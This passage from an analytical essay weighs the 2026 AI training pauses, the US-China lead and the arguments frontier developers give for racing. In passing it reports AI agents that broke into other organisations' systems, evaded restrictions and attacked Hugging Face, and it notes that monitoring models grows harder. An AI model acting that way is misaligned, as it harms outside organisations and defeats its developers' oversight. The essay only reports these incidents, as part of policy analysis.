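The two delays would have very different effects if development sped up. If each generation has to wait for help from the one before, a 14-day delay allows up to 26 generations a year, while a delay of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. For a company that now produces a major new model every four months, losing the full 14 days each time would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, while losing 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. Anthropic's 14-day wait therefore does little to slow development at present speeds,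 and would slow it substantially only if a generation took weeks.

### Whether rivals slowed and what it cost

At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first Claude for about six months, at a commercial cost. The delay did not stop OpenAI from launching ChatGPT, the product that did most to start the present race, in November 2022, before Claude was on the market.

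OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at different times in 2026. When OpenAI paused training in September, Anthropic still planned to begin pre-training its next model in November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, OpenAI described its pause as a real competitive loss and added that it has to make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply.

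AI companies have agreed more readily to outside inspection than to slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but he left limits on the rate of progress to agreements among companies and governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay. But he said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

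Musk's distinction matters for judging the pauses. A company that trains a model but does not release it has not slowed frontier development, although it may have prevented misuse. Using the unreleased model for research may even speed up work on the company's next one.

An outside estimate suggests that Anthropic was accelerating before its delay. METR, an evaluator that Anthropic had given access in October, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, even a year with six weeks of no progress would bring about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. Anthropic delayed only pre-training, so it probably lost less than six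 weeks of progress.

Amodei nonetheless called the delay substantial, because American companies are so closely matched and are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and investors may have judged the delay too short to matter.

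Some of the work also benefits Anthropic whatever its rivals do. During the delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and better protection of its AI models keeps competitors from stealing them. In the theoretical models of dangerous races, every precaution is a loss of speed, but six weeks of guarding trade secrets also benefits the company that does it.

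### Why the pauses are hard to interpret

Hill and Stein could compare ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups that cared less about being first. Frontier AI has no such comparison group. Nobody can observe how long OpenAI would test a model if it had no competitors, or whether a monopolist would have paused for longer in September. Companies without close rivals also cut corners to save money.

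The pauses of August and September followed cases in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems or evaded restrictions. These cases gave the companies a reason of self-interest to stop, because an agent that ignores its limits can harm its own developer, and customers, courts and regulators may hold the company responsible. OpenAI's conduct therefore shows that a developer under competition will stop when something has visibly gone wrong, but it is much weaker evidence that a developer would stop for a danger nobody has yet seen.

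The November delay looks like a better test, since Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one prompted it, but Anthropic may have been responding to evidence about the danger, to its public position, or to both. Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down, the summer's incidents and the speed of AI-assisted research. The delay also came amid calls for regulation, which a company can hope to influence by acting first.

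Outsiders also have to trust the companies about what they gave up. Only Anthropic knows whether it would have been ready to start pre-training in November. A shortage of chips or an unsolved technical problem could have caused part of the delay. Embedded evaluators could check such claims, but Mowshowitz argues that the companies have not given them the full access they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, competition is limiting inspections that would help rivals trust each other.

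### How far China is behind

The best Chinese AI models do about as well on tests as the best American ones did an average of seven months earlier, according to findings by the research group Epoch AI reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts it at three to six. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

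These figures are not all independent, and they share a weakness. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often wait months to release their best models, while some Chinese companies appear to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analyst would add about two months to the American lead for this reason. The gap also differs by task and seems smallest in coding, the task that matters most for automating AI research.

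Perceptions of the lead can change within days. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and a host of ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* said that it had shattered the illusion of a growing American lead. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, a policy that depends on having a "significant lead" leaves much to the judgment of the company applying it.

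### What an American slowdown would do

According to ChinaTalk's analysis, Chinese AI developers would slow down if American ones did, because they depend on following the Americans. The usual assumption is that they would keep their speed, so that each month of American restraint would shorten the American lead by a month.

It calls this dependence "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind others. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Followers can also buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months later, read about techniques that have already worked, or steal secrets.

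To estimate what drafting is worth, ChinaTalk builds on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the latter rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has risen with computing power in the past, an advantage of that size should give a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 months of this for China, which leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the one that Epoch observes.

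ChinaTalk therefore estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow. It then considers two ways of slowing down.

The first is to restrict what American companies use for research, such as computing power or AI assistance. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a large cut in computing power costs less time than one might expect. If a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving costs 3.25 months. The table extends the institute's estimate on two assumptions about drafting, and its figures are not ChinaTalk's own:

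| Share of computing power that American laboratories keep | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting is always worth 6.5 months | Lead if drafting always recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to shrink the lead but not eliminate it. The table supports this for a cut of one half. For a cut of three quarters, whether any lead remains depends on which assumption about drafting is right.

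The second way is to continue research at full speed but hold finished models back for longer. ChinaTalk points out that this is not pacing, because the frontier keeps moving. It would, however, deprive Chinese developers of new models to learn from. Suppose that American companies now keep a model for two months and Chinese ones match it seven months after its release, so that the true gap is nine months. The Americans then hold every model for another six months:

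| | True gap | Gap between released models |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 9 months | 7 months |
| Longer delay, if Chinese progress depends entirely on American releases | 15 months | 7 months |
| Longer delay, if it does not depend on them at all | 9 months | 1 month |

The true gap does not shrink in either case, so ChinaTalk thinks release delays would preserve or even widen the American lead. The commercial cost could be large in the last row, where customers would see Chinese products almost as good as American ones. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals.

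### Doubts about the slowdown analysis

The estimate of 6.5 months for distillation rests on little evidence. According to ChinaTalk, the institute calibrated it partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. This shows that a weak model can learn a lot from a strong one, but the experiment doesn't measure how many months a nearly equal competitor gains on the many tasks that matter.

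The conversion from computing power to time is uncertain too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, counts a tenfold advantage as one to two years. The institute's figures imply about 11 months. The predicted lead matches the one Epoch observed, which gives the institute's figures some support, but a larger computing advantage combined with more drafting would produce the same match.

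Chinese developers might also be close behind because they use computing power more efficiently. ChinaTalk rejects this explanation because American companies can run more experiments, so they should find at least as many improvements, and because Chinese discoveries also spread to the United States. But if the explanation were correct, much of China's progress would continue during an American slowdown.

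A more basic objection is that followers can change their strategy. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he said copying could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. If American releases became rarer, other Chinese companies would have more reason to do their own research. Estimates from years when following was easy may not hold after that.

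American companies are already trying to end distillation. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says new defences have cut this collection by 90% to 99% but may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, and it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk adds that users can still see a coding model's actions even when its reasoning is hidden.

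If the defences against imitation work, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, giving the United States more time to work on safety. But ChinaTalk expects an American halt to slow China down because Chinese developers imitate American ones. Without imitation, they would not slow down, and each month of a halt would shorten the lead by a full month.

### Whether Beijing is in the same race

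Astral Codex Ten argued in 2025 that the two countries have different goals, which none of these calculations take into account. It said Chinese leaders accepted that their models would lag by a year or two while they caught up in chips, and hoped to win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. It took their apparent calm about the lag as a sign that they did not expect superintelligence.

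That is an inference from conduct, and a government that could not get enough chips would have to accept a lag whatever it believed. Individual companies also have other aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, bet on general AI after ChatGPT appeared, and he warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it learned to do original work. In June 2026, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted that China would match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington, before the end of the year. The American think tank IAPS expected China to do so by February 2027.

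Beijing has also been willing to slow its own companies. In *China's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalled that Chinese firms held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules and approved the first products. China was behind at the time, but the fear of falling further behind did not prevent the delay. However, the regulators were mainly concerned with political and social content, and Sheehan thinks their later rules have burdened companies without blocking releases.

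In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control, and Chinese regulators were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. But when Amodei called for pacing in September, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem.

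### Controls and talks

The American government has mostly treated AI as a race. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", and President Trump rejected Amodei's call too. But like the companies, the government responded more when a particular model looked dangerous than it did to a general warning. The Next Web reports that Anthropic withheld its most powerful model in 2026, then released it, and that the White House then shut it down. On the ChinaTalk podcast, Sheehan's host called the result an unofficial system of approval before release.

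The United States has tried to slow China mainly through export controls. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the resulting shortage helps explain why some Chinese developers copy instead of building everything themselves. Smuggling and renting computers abroad weaken the controls. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports keeping the controls while seeking cooperation on safety.

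A longer lead could make American restraint less risky, but Chinese officials may see the measures that extend it as an attempt to hold their country down, which is the security dilemma again. China already argues that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trade practice and proof that the United States wants technological dominance. Beijing cannot tell from a chip restriction whether Washington will use the time it gains to work on safety or to race faster.

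The United States and China agreed to talk about AI. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

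Neither government agreed to limit how fast it develops AI. Each could still learn through an incident channel about dangers that only the other has found, if both are willing to report their failures. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about letting companies publish their models. But judging by how Beijing handled COVID-19, she expects it to tighten control at home and keep the details from other countries.

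## How racers justify racing

People who keep building a technology that they call dangerous usually explain why. In speeches, essays, letters and court documents about AI, they give five main reasons:

- Someone will build it anyway.
- It is better for us to have it than for them.
- A lead now will buy time for safety later.
- A careful leader raises everyone's standards.
- Delay itself costs lives or wealth.

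Most speakers combine several of these. Each reason depends on different facts, so a speaker can be right about one and wrong about another.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two helped found OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

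In May 2023 Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that superintelligence costs less to build every year and that the number of builders is growing quickly. Stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, they said, and even that might fail (Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, a Romanian report on their statement). In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly called humanity's coming test "both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)) and wrote that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast.

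The argument that the technology can't be stopped can mean that no developer could stop it alone, or that all of them together couldn't. The first claim can be true when the second is false, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, made only the first claim. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

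The letter's signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge would help in a stag hunt, where each side's doubt about the others can be enough to start a race. But people chose whether to sign, so the letter doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree. The signatories also asked only for the option to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown.

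The argument that a technology will be built anyway justifies speed only if rivals would build it almost as soon. If it would otherwise arrive five years later, there would be five more years of safety research before it did. The argument is therefore strongest when several developers are about equally advanced and don't depend on each other. Chinese developers don't fit that description if ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is right that they roughly halve their lag by following American developers.

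A defender could reply that falling costs will eventually bring the technology within reach of someone careless. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban could last forever, but it doesn't rule out a delay of a few years. Amodei seems to accept this distinction. In November 2026 he still called a pause infeasible, but he asked Congress for a legal speed limit, which makes sense only if lawmakers can change the pace.

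### When joining the race helps

Suppose a less careful builder will win the race if a careful company stays out. If the careful company joins, it has a chance *q* of winning instead, which would lower the risk of disaster by *g*. But joining also speeds up the whole field, which leaves less time for safety research and raises the risk by *h*, whoever wins. Joining therefore changes the risk by *h* − *qg*, which is a reduction only if *qg* is greater than *h*.

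If the risk is 20% when the company stays out, a few combinations give:

| Chance of displacing the careless builder (*q*) | Safety gained if it does (*g*) | Added risk from a faster field (*h*) | Risk if the company joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 points | 2 points | 19.5% |
| 25% | 10 points | 3 points | 20.5% |
| 25% | 5 points | 2 points | 20.75% |
| 10% | 10 points | 2 points | 21% |

A small error in any of the three numbers can change the answer, and founders have to guess all of them. They are also likely to overestimate *g*, because it measures how much more careful they are than their rivals. OpenAI's founders worried about Google. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace then left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sutskever also left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence. Each time, people worried about an existing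 builder started another one. The newcomers may still have made the field safer, but nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without them.

The same calculation applies to a single employee. An engineer may say that refusing a job would change nothing, because an equally good engineer would take it. If so, taking the job does little good either. She has a better case for taking it if she would do the work differently from her replacement, for instance by reporting a failed test that the other engineer would ignore.

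The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the moral form of this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In a well-known example from Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will get it. If only results matter, George should probably accept.

Glover took this reasoning seriously but showed how it can go wrong. In his example, 100 armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that harms too small to notice still count as shares of the total. Likewise, a developer that brings a dangerous technology forward by a week can't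 ignore that week just because it is short.

Glover also considered side effects, since refusing to take part may influence others and taking part may make a person's next compromise easier. Williams made a deeper objection, that a person has a special responsibility for what she does herself, whatever others would have done in her place. On that view, Rotblat's decision to leave the Manhattan Project could be right even though the bomb was built without him.

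### "Better us than them"

The White House's plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake.

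The argument depends heavily on whether courts and voters can restrain the government that controls powerful AI, and doesn't require Americans to be more virtuous than anyone else. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that AI could become "the ultimate tool of autocracy". Human soldiers may refuse an unlawful order, but an army of automated drones would obey it, and AI could work out the private details of every citizen's life from public information. But Amodei thinks American law isn't ready for these dangers either, so an American victory would not be enough to prevent them.

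Chinese officials make their own version of this argument, warning of an American monopoly. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's progress and preserve American hegemony. Each government can therefore cite the other's ambitions as a reason to hurry.

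OpenAI's version of this justification has changed since 2015, when "them" was Google. In their statement of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman preferred an industry with many successful companies to a race with a "sole winner" (Mint's *People must remain in control of future*). OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* explains that the company considers a future with widely distributed power safer. Distributing power widely would reduce the danger of one company ruling everyone, but it also means more competitors, which raises the risk of disaster in several of the formal models.

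Racers who argue "better us than them" assume that a lead in AI would bring lasting power and that the winner could control what it had built. Bauschard (2026) doubts both assumptions in *The Race to What?*. He asks which capabilities a country would need to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control it.

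His objection is strong because the two assumptions work against each other. More powerful technology makes it more plausible that a small lead would be decisive, but less plausible that the winner would stay in control of it. A defender of racing has to argue for a middle range, in which AI is powerful enough to decide a conflict but remains under its owner's control. Amodei's position fits that range, since he believes careful developers can build AI safely.

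Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races may still lose, or may provoke a war while racing. Governments can count missiles, but AI systems are hard to count and assess, so two rivals could each go to war expecting to win.

Keeping a lead also conflicts with agreeing to slow down. Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" over China while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, applies Roussel and colleagues' model to this plan. Trump's slogan and the American Treasury secretary's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China led both imply that the winner would gain the largest possible advantage. In the model, restraint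 is hardest to justify when the winner's advantage is that large.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that would keep it permanently in second place. But he thinks the United States could threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both sides. In that case, the United States would be bargaining with its present advantage and would have to be willing to give up part of it.

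### "A lead now buys time for safety later"

Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead over China would let the United States use some of that time for safety work when the most dangerous systems arrived. A country with a lead of only a few weeks would not have that option. This is the most direct claim that racing and safety are compatible, and the arithmetic can support it.

Suppose that at a moderate pace, the dangerous stage is 24 months away and the leader will be four months ahead when it arrives. If the leader races, the stage arrives in 18 months, but the leader will be eight months ahead. Racing removes six months of safety work before the dangerous stage and adds four months during it. Racing therefore helps only if a month of safety work on the later systems is worth more than a month and a half on the earlier ones.

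Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, the months that a race uses up today are much more valuable than those of 2023, which weakens the case for racing now.

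The argument also requires the leader to use its lead to work on safety. David Sacks's remark that "every month counts" illustrates why this may be difficult. Someone who thinks a lead of six to nine months is too small to risk may think the same of a longer one, particularly if the benefits of leading grow as the technology improves. The lead is also national, but individual companies decide how to use it. If American companies are only a few months apart, one that spends six months on safety may fall behind an American rival even if the United States stays ahead of China. Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries coordinate, with government support where competition law is an obstacle.

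OpenAI has also cited safety as a reason to start early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems is safer than a sudden leap, because people can learn from each one while the stakes are low. This is a good reason to release systems in small steps, but it doesn't require releasing them quickly. If a new system arrives before anyone has learned much from the last, most of the benefit is lost.

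### "A careful leader raises everyone's standards"

In what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top," a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market forces then push its competitors to adopt it. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

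If the careful company's example lowers the risk by *t* even when a rival wins, joining helps when *qg* + (1 − *q*)*t* is greater than *h*. In the last row of the table, where the company had only a 10% chance of winning, joining raised the risk from 20% to 21%. If its example also lowers the rival's risk by two percentage points, joining reduces the risk to 19.2%. A company that will probably lose can therefore still lower the risk by joining, provided that others copy it.

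Some practices do spread between competitors. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators, and that by November it had announced that researchers from METR and Apollo Research would assess its models. OpenAI had another reason to let them in, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and California was suing it over the incident.

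Examples of companies slowing down because a competitor did are harder to find. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may still respond, but inspections and published risk reports burden a company less than losing six weeks of training. Competitors also have trouble copying methods they can't see. When asked whether Anthropic's methods were safe, Altman said that he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either.

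Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that a company that takes the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. The first doesn't make up for the second if even the best practices aren't good enough, as he believes. He adds that Anthropic could pursue the strategy from second place, since Amodei says it also works to some extent from behind. Amodei would reply that it works less well there. They therefore disagree about how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back, and how much the field would slow down if it did. Neither has offered an estimate.

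### "Delay costs lives"

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so in his view every delay means deaths that AI could have prevented. Altman and Brockman also believe they must keep building smarter AI, and cite science, medicine, business and cyber defence as reasons (Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026)).

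Delaying AI could cause deaths that AI would have prevented, but it could also lower the chance of a disaster. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. If a disaster would kill all eight billion people now alive, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses as long as it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points.

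People who also count future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. People who think that the worst realistic disaster would kill far fewer than everyone, or that AI could extend healthy life by centuries, would need a larger reduction.

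The comparison favours delay only if the extra time makes the technology safer. Developers might waste that time, or a careless rival might use it to catch up. Defenders of speed can add that disease kills people today, whereas the danger from AI is uncertain. But whether and when AI would produce cures is also uncertain.

Faster AI is also only one way to get treatments to patients sooner. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. Halving that would save almost four years, more than the extra year or two he hopes pacing would provide for safety work. He wants regulators to reform drug approval while developers slow frontier AI development, and a government that wants to save lives quickly can do both.

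### How companies and politicians talk about the race

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. It creates a climate of fear in which people stop discussing the technology's aims, and it can start a real race. A review of ethical guidelines for AI, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), likewise concludes that such talk makes precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely.

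Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but that almost everyone promoting the strong version of the story was in the West, and that the real race to AGI was mainly between American companies.

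Transformer traces the story's history, drawing on a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues. In 2017 China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese companies. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on the technology to counter China. Both won large contracts in the same period, including one worth $249 million for Scale.

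The belief that China is racing doesn't settle what the United States should do about it. President Biden's officials later used that belief to justify restrictions on chip exports, while under Trump it became an argument for less regulation.

Both parties in Congress accept the argument that America must win the AI race against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which a leading Republican said America had to beat China, a leading Democrat said she wanted to win too, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, found that industry representatives frequently appealed to competition between countries. China also served as a warning against regulation, as when the head of one AI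 company cautioned senators against adopting China's rules.

This research shows who tells the story and who gains from it, but not how policy would have differed without it. It also relies heavily on public statements, and a government could race without announcing it. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they warned that American policy could change this. If it did, the story would have helped cause the race it describes.

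### What the public prefers

The American public seems to care less about developing AI quickly than its leaders do. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, surveyed about 3,100 American adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose speed. But 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

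People could easily give both answers because the question about rules didn't mention China, and the question about leading other countries didn't mention any downside. Respondents didn't have to choose between safety and staying ahead, the choice that defenders of racing say the country faces.

Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. 64% said that nobody should ever develop it, or that nobody should until scientists had proved it safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. Proof of safety is an attractive condition, and the institute didn't ask respondents what they would give up for it. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, so they can't show how people reacted to those incidents.

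### Self-interest and sound arguments

The people who defend racing often profit from it. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay, and Transformer reports that the fund manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. People who argue for slowing down can benefit too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed limits on everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, who founded an AI start-up, objected in November that such rules would let the largest laboratories shut out newcomers.

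The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people do harm without feeling guilty, which he called moral disengagement. They don't have to abandon their moral standards, because they can persuade themselves that the standards don't apply. Bandura described eight ways of doing this, and several resemble the arguments for racing:

| Bandura's mechanism | How it might appear in a race |
|---|---|
| Citing a worthy purpose | "We are doing this to cure disease." |
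| Comparing oneself with someone worse | "Our rivals are less careful." |
| Shifting responsibility to others | "Competition leaves us no choice." |
| Spreading responsibility over a group | "Everyone in the industry is doing it." |
| Playing down the consequences | "The danger is exaggerated." |

In 2005 Bandura, Michael Osofsky and Philip Zimbardo published a study of staff at American prisons that carried out death sentences. Those who took part in the executions used such justifications more than colleagues who had no role in them. This could mean that the justifications make the work bearable, or that people who already believe them volunteer for it. The study also can't show that AI developers reason the same way.

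Racers' arguments may be right even if racers have a financial interest in making them. A company may be more careful than its rivals, and AI may cure diseases. People with a financial interest in a conclusion are more likely to accept weak evidence for it, which is a good reason to check the evidence, but their interest doesn't make the conclusion false. Slowing down can also be profitable, so suspicion of motives is no basis for choosing between it and racing.

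One way to test a justification for racing is to ask what would change the speaker's mind. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei hasn't explained why he thinks building AI safely is possible, or how he would find out if it weren't. Altman and Brockman have written that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they have begun to describe a test, in which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which they say has become harder as the models have improved.
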